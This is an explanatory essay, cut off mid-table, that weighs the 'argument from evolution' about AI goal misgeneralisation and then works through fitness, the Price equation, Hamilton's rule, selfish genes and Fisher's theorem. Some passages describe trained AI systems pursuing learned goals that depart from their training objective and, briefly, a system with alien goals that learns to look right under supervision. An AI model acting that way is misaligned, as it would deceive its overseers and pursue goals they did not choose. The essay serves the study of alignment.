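# Evolution as an optimiser of gene proliferation, and how far it can be compared with AI training

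## The argument from evolution and what it is meant to show

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms leave descendants become more common from one generation to the next. It shaped human beings, yet most people don't go through life trying to leave as many descendants as they can. They want good meals and the company of their friends, and many of them use contraception. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, think this holds a lesson for machines. Companies build modern AI by adjusting a system over and over so that it scores better on some measure, and these researchers argue that the finished system may care about something other than the measure. This is the argument from evolution. In steps, it runs:

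1. Evolution optimised humans for gene proliferation, that is, for spreading copies of their genes.
2. Humans do not pursue gene proliferation.
3. AI training resembles evolution in the relevant way.
4. So a trained AI need not pursue, or will not pursue, what its training optimised it for.

The argument from evolution has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a selected system may end up with goals other than the selection criterion. In the strong version, it will do so by default, and its goals will differ drastically from that criterion. A developer who accepts only the weak version has a reason to check what goals a trained system has. A developer who accepts the strong version should expect to find that those goals are far from the training criterion, and should doubt that more training of the same kind will help.

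### Selection and training

Natural selection occurs whenever organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those affect how many offspring survive. A gene is a unit of heredity, and alleles are its alternative forms. Suppose a population carries two alleles of one gene in equal numbers. Each copy of allele A leaves an average of four copies in the next generation, and each copy of B leaves three. Biologists call this average the allele's fitness. After seven generations, A outnumbers B by (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5 to 1, and makes up 88% of the copies. Mutation, meaning random change in the genes, keeps supplying new alleles. Most are harmful or have no effect, but a few help, and over a very long time the helpful ones accumulate to produce organs such as eyes and brains.

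An allele can also become more common by luck, because its carriers happened to survive a flood or a hard winter. Over many generations, this random drift alone can spread a useless allele through a whole species, so a species can have traits that selection never favoured.

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, explains the machine side with pictures of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The task is to turn those 30,000 numbers into a single answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A neural network does this with a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Programmers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's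 answers are on a set of example pictures, and let a computer reduce it by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters at once, by a small step, in the direction that lowers the loss most:

Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ

Here θ is the set of parameters, J is the loss and ε is the step size. Training repeats this step many times.

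Often there is no answer key, but a system can still be trained by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a program or a human rater gives the result a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Chatbot developers combine the methods by first training a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then using rewards based on human ratings to turn it into an assistant.

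### Intended goal, training objective and learned goal

An AI's intended goal, training objective and learned goal are easily confused. The intended goal is what its developers want it to pursue. The training objective is the loss or reward used to adjust the system. The learned goal is what the trained system pursues.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of an AI that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things earn the same reward, so the reward alone cannot distinguish them. Their behaviour differs in later mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The door-seeker still goes to the door, while the red-seeker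 goes, just as competently, to a red object. This kind of change, between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets, is called a distribution shift. Redness was a proxy that matched the reward in training but not after the shift.

The intended goal can differ from both the training objective and the learned goal. If the developers wanted a robot that leads people out of burning buildings, a reward for reaching doors was already a poor match for that goal, because the robot would earn the full reward for reaching a cupboard door. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the training objective to the intended goal outer alignment, and the problem of matching the learned goal to the training objective inner alignment. They also point out that a system may have no learned goal at all. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, as it was designed to, without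 having any goal.

To carry the human case over to AI, the argument has to pair up the parts of the two processes roughly like this:

| Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| The genome | The network's parameters |
| Gene proliferation | The training objective |
| The ancestral environment, in which selection produced our present traits | The training data and tasks |
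| Human drives, such as hunger, lust and care for children | The learned goal |
| The modern world | The situations the AI meets after training |
| (nothing) | The developers' intended goal |

Critics dispute several of these pairings, especially the pairing of the genome with the parameters, because a genome builds a brain that then learns for years on its own. The empty cell reflects the fact that natural selection had no designer who wanted anything, so a couple who use contraception are not defying anyone's intentions. The human case can therefore be evidence only about the gap between the training objective and the learned goal, not about whether developers will manage to write down an objective that matches what they want. If they have written down a bad one, a learned goal that departs from it could in principle be closer to the intended goal or much further away.

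### From taste buds to superintelligence

The argument began as a point about human psychology. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than maximisers of fitness. They meant that people act on inherited mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, and don't work out for themselves how to spread their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), with their sentence. Fifty thousand years ago, he wrote, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable foods. The same taste buds now lead them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. He argued that a person who was deliberately trying to spread their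 own alleles would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He also compared organisms to a toaster, which was designed to make toast but won't reshape itself to fit a whole loaf, because the purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the toaster.

That essay contains no claim about AI. In another early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave humans any motive besides inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how far an organism spreads its genes through both its own offspring and its relatives. Human brains can evidently reason about how to spread genes. A species motivated only by genetic fitness would look grim to us. Women past the menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too ill to contribute more than they consumed.

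In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues put the human case into the vocabulary of machine learning. They described evolution as an optimiser that selected human brains, which were themselves optimisers with their own objectives. They made only the weak version of the argument from evolution, and rested their case about AI on other arguments. In a footnote, they warned that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny and called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving one instance of it.

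Yudkowsky made much stronger claims in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone. He argued that training a system hard on an exact loss does not give it the goal of minimising that loss. Humans are "the only case we know about" in which an outer process of optimisation produced a general intelligence, and they did not come to want what it optimised them for. He expected AI training to repeat this, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to failed predictions, but a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case and differs elsewhere causes no errors to correct. Competence should therefore carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. He also thought that humans broke with evolution's criterion late, during a burst of technology that included contraception and was very fast by the standards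 of natural selection, rather than when farming began.

His colleague Nate Soares built on this the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but its good behaviour does not, and used human evolution as the central analogy. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not reason about genes. Humans can, but gaining that ability did not make them eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks the same will happen with other minds "by default", though he grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance of preventing it than natural selection did.

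In 2025 the two men published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book uses the evolutionary story to challenge the natural assumption that if we keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, we will end up with friendly AIs. The book also returns to the junk food example, and Lawfare picks out its mentions of ice cream and Doritos. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book the day it came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He put its core claim broadly, saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want outside the setting that produced it from knowing that selection or training did so. Another critic, in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, accepts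 that the comparison with evolution is the book's main argument but thinks training is more like selective breeding.

The example is now ordinary teaching material. Hanada calls it famous in his lecture notes for third- and fourth-year undergraduates, which are based on a course he taught in 2023/24 and 2024/25. He explains that pleasure, love and curiosity were in line with leaving offspring in the environment where humans evolved, but no longer are. He compares this to a classifier that learned that white animals are dogs, a rule that worked well on its training pictures.

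### Evidence or illustration

Hanada uses human evolution as an illustration to help students see how a system can do well in training and still have the "wrong" objective. Once they see that, they could forget about evolution and think directly about the classifier, so a mistake about biology would do little harm to his point. Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence, a data point from which to predict what AI training will produce. His prediction depends on the two processes being similar, so every difference between natural selection and gradient descent that could affect the outcome weakens it.

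*The Standard Analogy*, by Zack M. Davis, is a dialogue about this disagreement. Doomimir, the pessimist, promises empirical evidence that current methods will fail and then brings up human evolution. Simplicia, the optimist, is exasperated because she had hoped for evidence about AI. She says that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time, and it works. She cites researchers who trained a network on arithmetic with remainders, looked inside, and found that it had learned a proper procedure. Doomimir replies that this is a fact about one narrow task, and that humans are "our only example" of an outer process producing general intelligence.

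The human case strongly supports the weak version of the argument, because if a process of the relevant kind has produced a mind that doesn't want what the process selected for, then such processes can produce one. It gives much less support to the strong version, that such processes almost always produce a gap between criterion and goal. If they almost always do, the human case was nearly certain to show a gap, and if they do half the time, the chance was one in two. The human case therefore favours "almost always" over "half the time" by only about two to one, even on the generous assumption that it is fully comparable. Among views about how often such gaps occur, it counts heavily only against the view that they are rare.

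Yudkowsky would answer that he has a mechanism as well as a data point: training does not correct goals that go wrong only outside it. That is fair, but his argument then rests mostly on the mechanism, which researchers can examine directly in AI systems. His remark about the only known case is also four years old. Large AI models now work across so many subjects that they are plausibly further cases, and researchers can test what they pursue.

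### What the premises require

The claim that evolution optimised humans for gene proliferation is true in the sense the argument needs only if a single criterion stayed constant during selection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that our ancestors were optimised "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". Hubinger and colleagues say only that evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness "to a first approximation".

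Davis's Simplicia has a sharper worry, which is that fitness, on one definition, is simply whatever got selected. By that standard, a farmer who breeds cows for milk is actually breeding them for fitness, which is an odd way to talk. If we describe our ancestors the way we describe the cows, selection favoured mating, hunting, gathering, finding allies and avoiding disease, and people still want much of that. The gap between the selection criterion and people's goals looks enormous if we describe the criterion abstractly as fitness, but fairly modest if we describe it in these concrete terms. Anyone who makes the argument from evolution needs to give a reason for preferring the abstract description.

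The claim that humans do not pursue gene proliferation can be about their motives or about the results of their behaviour. The claim about motives is hard to deny, since hardly anybody cares how common their alleles are. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. The claim about results is easier to dispute, because a species could spread its genes very well without wanting to, and there are now more than eight billion humans. The weak version of the argument depends only on the claim about motives. The strong version predicts a drastic departure, so it requires evidence that human behaviour has moved, or will move, far from what would spread human genes.

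The argument needs AI training to resemble evolution in whatever respect produced the gap in humans, since any two processes resemble each other in some way. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* offers a mathematical resemblance. Under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution behaves in the limit like gradient descent. This supports the argument, but it concerns how the two processes make changes, and the gap may have arisen from something else. Simplicia suggests that it arose because selection "measures" only which alleles spread and doesn't otherwise guide how an animal thinks or acts, so the resulting drives depended on many accidents of ancestral life. AI developers, by contrast, can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want and can choose the training conditions. Doomimir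 doesn't dispute this difference, but he thinks a system with alien goals that had learned to look right would show the same good behaviour under close supervision.

Finally, the conclusion concerns whether an AI's goals match the training objective, while the fear is that they won't match the intended goal. To infer catastrophe from a mismatch, one must also assume that humans could live with few of the goals an AI might end up with. Doomimir adds this premise. He argues that if a good future requires 100 bits of information in the AI's goals, training has to pick out one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, and he compares this to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost folios with a program that imitates the surviving texts. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the reconstruction were only approximately right.

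## What it means for a gene to proliferate

The argument from evolution starts with a claim about gene proliferation, so we need to specify how we measure it. We could count an allele's copies, calculate its share of all the copies of that gene in the population, or count the children of the people who carry it. Biologists use the word "fitness" for several of these measures, which can give different results.

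### Fitness and its arithmetic

An organism's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. Like an allele's fitness, this is an average, so a healthy young mouse that drowns before it breeds had high fitness even though it left no offspring. Luck of this kind matters a great deal for new alleles. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues recount the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 result that a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring on average has only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction.

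Fitness can be absolute or relative. Absolute fitness is the number of copies an allele leaves, which was 4 for allele A and 3 for allele B in the earlier example. Relative fitness is that number divided by a common reference. If A is the reference, its relative fitness is 1 and B's is 0.75. The table shows the two alleles starting from equal numbers, first with these fitnesses and then in a much harsher world where each leaves only a tenth as many copies.

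| Generation | A and B copies, fitnesses 4 and 3 | A and B copies, fitnesses 0.4 and 0.3 | A's share in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 10 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 and 30 | 4,000 and 3,000 | 57% |
| 3 | 640 and 270 | 640 and 270 | 70% |
| 5 | 10,240 and 2,430 | 102 and 24 | 81% |
| 7 | 163,840 and 21,870 | 16 and 2 | 88% |

A's share depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so it rises to 88% in both worlds, even though the population in the harsher one is nearly extinct. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, a paper on forecasting how well populations match a changing environment, warns conservationists that changes in allele frequency can reveal only relative fitness. A genotype may therefore be spreading while the whole population declines.

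Counting offspring per lifetime also ignores how fast organisms reproduce. Smith and colleagues consider organisms that give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1. They leave 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring each, and their numbers grow at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If we double both rates, each organism still leaves two offspring, but the growth rate doubles to 0.2. In a population with room to grow, an allele that raises both rates in proportion will therefore spread, even though its carriers leave no more offspring per lifetime.

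Even the average number of offspring can mislead when conditions vary. Suppose an annual plant's seeds can either sprout this year or wait in the soil, and half of all years are droughts. A sprouted seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a waiting seed survives either way. If every seed of one type sprouts, that type multiplies by 4 in good years and by 0 in droughts, for an average of 2. If half the seeds of a second type sprout, it multiplies by 2.5 in good years and by 0.5 in droughts, for an average of 1.5. The first type has the higher average but dies out in the first drought, while the second grows by a quarter over each pair of one good year and one drought, since 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Biologists call the second type's strategy bet-hedging. To predict which type will last, they multiply the yearly growth factors instead of averaging them.

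### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that covers all of these cases. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as height, and z̄ is its average in the population. Each parent has a relative fitness w, scaled so that the average is 1, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is the sum of two parts. The first, the covariance of fitness and trait, measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second, the average of w times Δz, measures transmission, meaning any systematic difference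 between parents and offspring.

We can check this on alleles A and B. Treat each copy as a parent, and let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so z̄ is A's share. The average absolute fitness is 3.5, so the relative fitnesses are 4/3.5 and 3/3.5, or about 1.14 and 0.86. The covariance is 1/14, or about 0.071. If every copy is faithful, the transmission part is zero and A's share rises from 50% to 57.1%, as in the table. If 1% of A's copies mutate into B, the transmission part is about −0.006 and A's share rises only to 56.6%.

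The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict anything without further facts about who leaves how many offspring. Gardner reports that some critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. The equation gives a general definition of selection that works for any trait, and it doesn't identify one trait that selection always favours. Fitness appears in every application as the growth rate of a lineage, alongside whatever trait happened to be correlated with growth in that generation. This gives some support to Simplicia's suspicion, in Davis's dialogue, that "selected for fitness" is less informative than it seems.

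### Helping relatives

An animal can also spread its alleles by helping its relatives to breed. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when an allele for such help will spread. His rule is

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, because an allele that one of them inherited from a parent has an even chance of being in the other.

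Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own, and as a result her full sister raises three more. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so an allele for this kind of help spreads. Counting copies directly gives the same answer. Each chick inherits a given allele from its mother with probability 1/2, so the helper loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries the helping allele with probability 1/2 and passes it to each of the three extra chicks with probability 1/2, for an average gain of three quarters of a copy. This assumes the allele is rare, so that the sister is unlikely to have it for any reason other than shared parents. If the help produced only one extra chick, the allele would become less common.

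Inclusive fitness extends this sum to everything an organism does. It counts the organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness. A man's nephews count toward his inclusive fitness only if they exist because of him, and any offspring he has only because others helped him count toward the helpers' inclusive fitness instead of his. Gardner compares this with personal fitness, which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those due to help from others. The two methods give different numbers for a single individual but the same total effect of selection across the population.

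He also derives Hamilton's rule from the Price equation, by fitting a straight line to individuals' fitness plotted against their inherited tendency to help. The line's slope is −c + rb, where c is the fitness an individual loses by helping, b is the fitness it gains from its partner's help, and r measures how closely the partner's tendency to help tracks its own. Selection favours helping when the slope is above zero. Because r here is a statistical association, it can be negative, when partners are less alike than random members of the population. That result made possible a theory of how spite evolves.

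In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist Edward O. Wilson attacked Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness in *The evolution of eusociality*. Eusocial animals, such as ants, live in colonies where most members never breed, and biologists had long considered them one of the theory's main successes. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that inclusive fitness gives correct answers only under narrow conditions, for instance when the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up. They thought that ordinary models of allele frequencies could explain such colonies without it. The following year 137 biologists signed a reply saying that the theory needs no such conditions and had made successful predictions, notably about the ratio of sons to daughters.

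Much of this disagreement comes from two readings of b and c. Gardner sides with the defenders, on the grounds that one can fit a straight line to any data, whether or not the real effects are additive. But on this reading, b and c describe only one population at one time. If it takes two birds to drive off a hawk, a lone helper achieves nothing, so b is tiny while helpers are rare and grows as they become common. Hamilton's rule remains true at every moment, but nobody could measure b once and use it to forecast the outcome. On the other reading, b and c are fixed benefits and costs that one could measure in advance, and the critics are right that the rule can fail.

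Both sides accept that a helping allele spreads when enough of the benefit reaches its own copies. They disagree about how useful it is to summarise this as a number for each individual. The disagreement matters a little for the argument from evolution, because its defenders often say that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness. If they said instead that alleles became common by causing their own spread, the dispute wouldn't affect their argument, but they would then have to explain what it would mean for a whole person to share that "goal".

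### Genes as heredity and genes as DNA

Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) is the best-known account of evolution that puts alleles at the centre. It builds on a view that the biologist George Williams had helped to develop. *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of the subject, explains that this view distinguishes replicators, which copy themselves faithfully, from vehicles, which interact with the environment. Replicators are usually genes and vehicles are usually organisms. A gene may pass through thousands of organisms, each of which lasts for one generation. *Forty years of The Selfish Gene are not enough* (Yanai and Lercher, 2016) quotes Dawkins's description of organisms as "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes".

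The word "molecules" there is misleading. A DNA sequence can last for thousands of generations, outlasting each molecule that carries it, as a poem outlasts the paper it is printed on. Biologists also use "gene" in two senses, which Bard (2017), in *C.H. Waddington's differences with the creators of the modern evolutionary synthesis*, traces to different groups of scientists. The mathematical geneticists who built modern evolutionary theory identified genes and alleles by the visible differences that selection could act on, as Gregor Mendel had with his peas. In the modern molecular sense, a gene is a DNA sequence with some function. The first, hereditary sense is the one that matters for selection. Haig (2012), in *The Strategic Gene*, calls genes in this sense "determinants of difference", whose effects we can state only by comparison with some alternative.

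*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay against using evolution to predict what AI will do, has a good test of the distinction. If selection favoured making as many copies of a molecule as possible, we would expect our cells to stockpile spare copies of the genome. DNA takes up a very small part of an animal's resources, so a few extra copies in each cell would add little to what the animal needs. Yet organisms generally don't make more copies than they need, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei.

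Selection doesn't favour hoarding DNA, because spare copies have no descendants. A liver cell with a hundred extra genomes would contain a hundred times more DNA, but the animal's young get their DNA from a sperm and an egg, and there would be no more young than before. The animal's fitness, w in the Price equation, would be unchanged apart from a small loss for the wasted material. Similarly, a person who froze a ton of their own DNA in a warehouse would not have achieved what evolution selected their ancestors for.

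According to the essay, some writers are also confused when they grant that people may want to pass on their traits but deny that people care about genes "specifically", because passing on traits to the next generation is just what propagating one's genes is. I think it is safer to conclude only that people can care about heredity without caring about DNA as a chemical. A violinist who teaches her adopted daughter to love music has passed on a trait, and may be fully satisfied, without making any of her own alleles more common.

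Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves or move to new places in the genome, are harder to classify. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize, where they broke chromosomes and caused mutations. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, note that these elements now make up the largest part of many plant, animal and fungal genomes. Most are parasites, although cells have put some to use.

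A transposable element spreads by making extra copies of itself. Unlike the extra copies in the liver cell, these can be passed on to offspring. If an element sits on one chromosome of a pair, half of the animal's young inherit it. If it inserts a second copy on a different chromosome, in the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, three quarters of the young inherit at least one. Extra copies in these cells therefore produce more copies in the next generation, even if the element does nothing for the animal. The essay accordingly places such elements on a spectrum between units of inheritance and things that merely replicate as molecules. Molecular copying is still distinct from inheritance, since a copy in a skin cell is not passed on, but for these sequences the two largely coincide.

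### Alleles that spread at their carriers' expense

Transposable elements are one kind of what biologists call selfish genetic elements, meaning DNA that increases its own transmission without benefiting the organism, and sometimes while harming it. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a chromosome has an even chance of going to any one of its young. The t haplotype in house mice, a block of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17, is a clear exception. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary one makes both kinds of sperm. Genes on the t produce proteins that impair the swimming of all his sperm, but sperm with the t also make a protein that stays inside them and partly repairs the damage, so they usually reach the egg first.

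*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect in descendants of wild Swiss mice. When male carriers were paired with ordinary females, 89.7% of the 175 pups inherited the t. When female carriers were paired with ordinary males, 51.8% of the 203 pups inherited it, about the 50% expected from fair inheritance.

The t does serious harm to its carriers. In this population, embryos with two copies died before birth, and when both parents were carriers, litters were about 40% smaller, at roughly four pups instead of seven. To check that mothers weren't eating some of their newborns, the researchers counted scars in the uterus and found that the usual number of embryos had implanted but many had died. *Selfish migrants* (Runge, Kokko and Lindholm, 2022) reports that when a female mates with both a carrier and an ordinary male,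 the carrier fathers only 11–19% of the pups.

Such an allele can spread even if it greatly reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. When a male fathers ten pups, an ordinary allele on one of his chromosomes passes to five of them on average, while the t passes to nine. If carrying the t cut his family to six pups, it would still pass to 5.4 of them on average, more than the ordinary allele's five. With 90% transmission, and counting only inheritance through fathers, the t keeps its advantage as long as it reduces a carrier's offspring by less than about 44%. In practice, the harm it does limits its spread as carriers become common and start mating with one another. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers at anywhere from none to about 30% of a population.

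If we apply the Price equation to this conflict and treat mice as the parents, the damage to carriers' families appears in the selection part, where it counts against the t. The biased inheritance appears in the transmission part, because a father whose chromosomes are half t passes on sperm that are nine tenths t. If we treat gene copies as the parents, the bias is part of the t's own fitness, and both effects count as selection. So whether selection "favours" the t depends on whether we are asking about mice or genes.

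The t seems to affect behaviour as well. In a long-term field study, young carriers were more likely than other mice to leave home. Runge and colleagues simulated populations spread over 49 patches of habitat and found that the t consistently evolved to make its carriers disperse more, especially from crowded places. A male carrier that leaves a crowd is less likely to have his sperm compete with another male's, and a carrier that moves to a place where the t is rare is less likely to mate with another carrier. An ordinary chromosome doesn't gain these benefits in the same way.

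Other genes can evolve to suppress a gene that biases its own transmission. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, and males in which it is active have more than 80% daughters. Biologists rarely see this effect because a gene on another chromosome silences the one on the X. Genes can also conflict without disrupting sperm. The *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* gives the example of a young animal feeding from its mother, where alleles inherited from the father favour taking more from her than alleles inherited from the mother do.

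### What did evolution select for?

At least four quantities could be what evolution selects for: an allele's share of the population, an individual's number of offspring, an individual's inclusive fitness, and the species' population size. The table shows how three outcomes score on each, counting offspring and population size in absolute numbers and holding other things equal.

| Outcome | Allele's share | Individual's offspring | Inclusive fitness | Species' numbers |
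|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird gives up one chick and her full sister raises three more | Rises, for the helping allele | Falls, for the helper | Rises | Rise |
| The t haplotype spreads among mice | Rises, for the t | Falls, for carriers | Falls | Fall |
| Every couple raises four children instead of two | No change | Rises | Rises | Rise |

Only the last two columns agree in every row, and even they can differ in cases the table doesn't include. For example, if an animal takes food from unrelated neighbours and so has one more surviving offspring while they have three fewer, its inclusive fitness rises but the species shrinks.

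The number of individuals in a species is the weakest candidate. Early twentieth-century biologists often explained traits as being for the good of the species, but Gardner recounts that by mid-century it had become clear that an individual's interests can conflict with those of its group. Selection can still act between groups, and he shows that one can divide the same total covariance either into effects on oneself and one's relatives or into differences between and within groups. Neither division guarantees that the group's interest prevails.

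An allele's share is closest to what selection changes directly, but it is a separate quantity for every gene. In a carrier mouse, the t haplotype gains from biased inheritance while the ordinary chromosome beside it loses, so no single outcome counts as success for all of the animal's DNA. Inclusive fitness is a better summary for a whole organism, because most genes have only an even chance of being passed to each offspring and can spread mainly by helping their carrier and its relatives reproduce. The claim that evolution optimised humans for one thing is most plausible if that thing is inclusive fitness, though Hubinger and colleagues add that this is true only to a first approximation.

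The choice of measure also affects what counts as a departure from gene proliferation. If a couple raises four children while every other couple raises six, they have doubled their own numbers, but their share of the gene pool has fallen. Human population growth has multiplied the copies of nearly every common human allele, but if every family had grown equally, no allele's share would have changed.

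## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Inclusive fitness may be the best single summary of what evolution selected for in whole organisms, but it doesn't follow that evolution maximises it. "Evolution maximises fitness" could mean that selection keeps raising some quantity, such as a population's average fitness. It could also mean that organisms come to look as if they were designed to leave as many descendants as possible, or that evolution has a goal. These claims are easily confused, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

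### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as a point on a landscape whose height is the population's average fitness. In this picture, selection moves the point uphill until it reaches a peak, though not necessarily the highest one. Machine learning researchers use the same picture upside down, with the loss as the height and gradient descent as a walk downhill. If the loss function and the examples stay fixed, a small enough step of gradient descent lowers the loss unless the ground at that point is flat. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether selection is similarly guaranteed to raise average fitness.

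The British geneticist R. A. Fisher seemed to have proved one in 1930. His fundamental theorem of natural selection says that the rate at which a population's average fitness increases equals its additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average, and the additive genetic part is what we can account for by adding up the separate effects of the alleles. For a population that reproduces in distinct generations, the theorem becomes

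Δw̄ = V / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness and V is the additive genetic variance.

Alleles A and B, with fitnesses of 4 and 3, fit this exactly. When they are equally common, the average fitness is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.25/3.5, or about 0.071. One generation later, A makes up 57.1% of the copies and the average is 3.571, as predicted. The rise stops once A has replaced B, because no variance remains.

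The theorem is exactly true but describes only part of the change in average fitness, on a reading that George Price proposed in 1972 and the mathematician Warren Ewens later brought into mainstream population genetics. The theorem seems to show that average fitness never falls, because a variance can't be negative, and Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. But in 1941 he constructed an example of an evolving population whose average fitness falls. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains how Price's reading reconciles the theorem with this example.

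The reading depends on what Fisher called an allele's average effect. Roughly, this is how much fitness would change, on average, if we gave a randomly chosen individual one more copy of the allele. Average effects can differ from one generation to the next, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* separates the total change in average fitness accordingly:

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here p stands for the frequencies of the alleles, b for their average effects, and p′ for the frequencies in the next generation. The term b·Δp is the change in mean fitness if the frequencies changed but the effects stayed the same. Fisher's theorem is about this term, which is never negative. The term p′·Δb comes from changes in the effects, and it can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first term.

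Average fitness as a whole rises reliably in models with one gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each type is. Birch notes that if we drop any of these assumptions, this rise is no longer guaranteed. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls and the population settles far from any fitness peak. This can happen in such models because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. An allele that helps a parent because of the parent's other genes can harm a child who inherits it without them.

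Theorists disagree about whether Fisher's theorem describes exactly the part of the change that natural selection causes. Ewens argues that it doesn't, and Birch agrees. Selection alters allele frequencies, which often determine the average effects, so selection also causes some of p′·Δb. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, if we count the rest of the population's genes as part of each allele's environment. Birch replies that when genes interact, selection can't act without changing that environment, so the constant environment Okasha describes never occurs. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most mathematical population geneticists now accept that the theorem is true but think nobody has yet found its biological significance.

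Even where selection raises average fitness, harmful mutations, new parasites and changes in climate lower it. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* puts the likely net improvement for a species at about zero, on average. Lasting gains in absolute fitness are also unlikely because populations can't keep growing. A population that grew by only 1% per generation would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand generations, and no species can sustain that growth for long.

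### How selection can leave everyone worse off

Average fitness can also fall in an asexual population with no mutation and no change in climate. Suppose cooperators and defectors meet in random pairs. Two cooperators that meet leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator leaves none. Offspring behave as their parent did.

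If cooperators make up a share p of the population, a cooperator can expect 3p offspring and a defector can expect 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector's number is higher whatever p is, so defectors spread. The population average is 1 + 3p − p², which falls as p falls, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. The table shows a population that starts with 1% defectors.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
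|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 93% | 2.78 | 4.71 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

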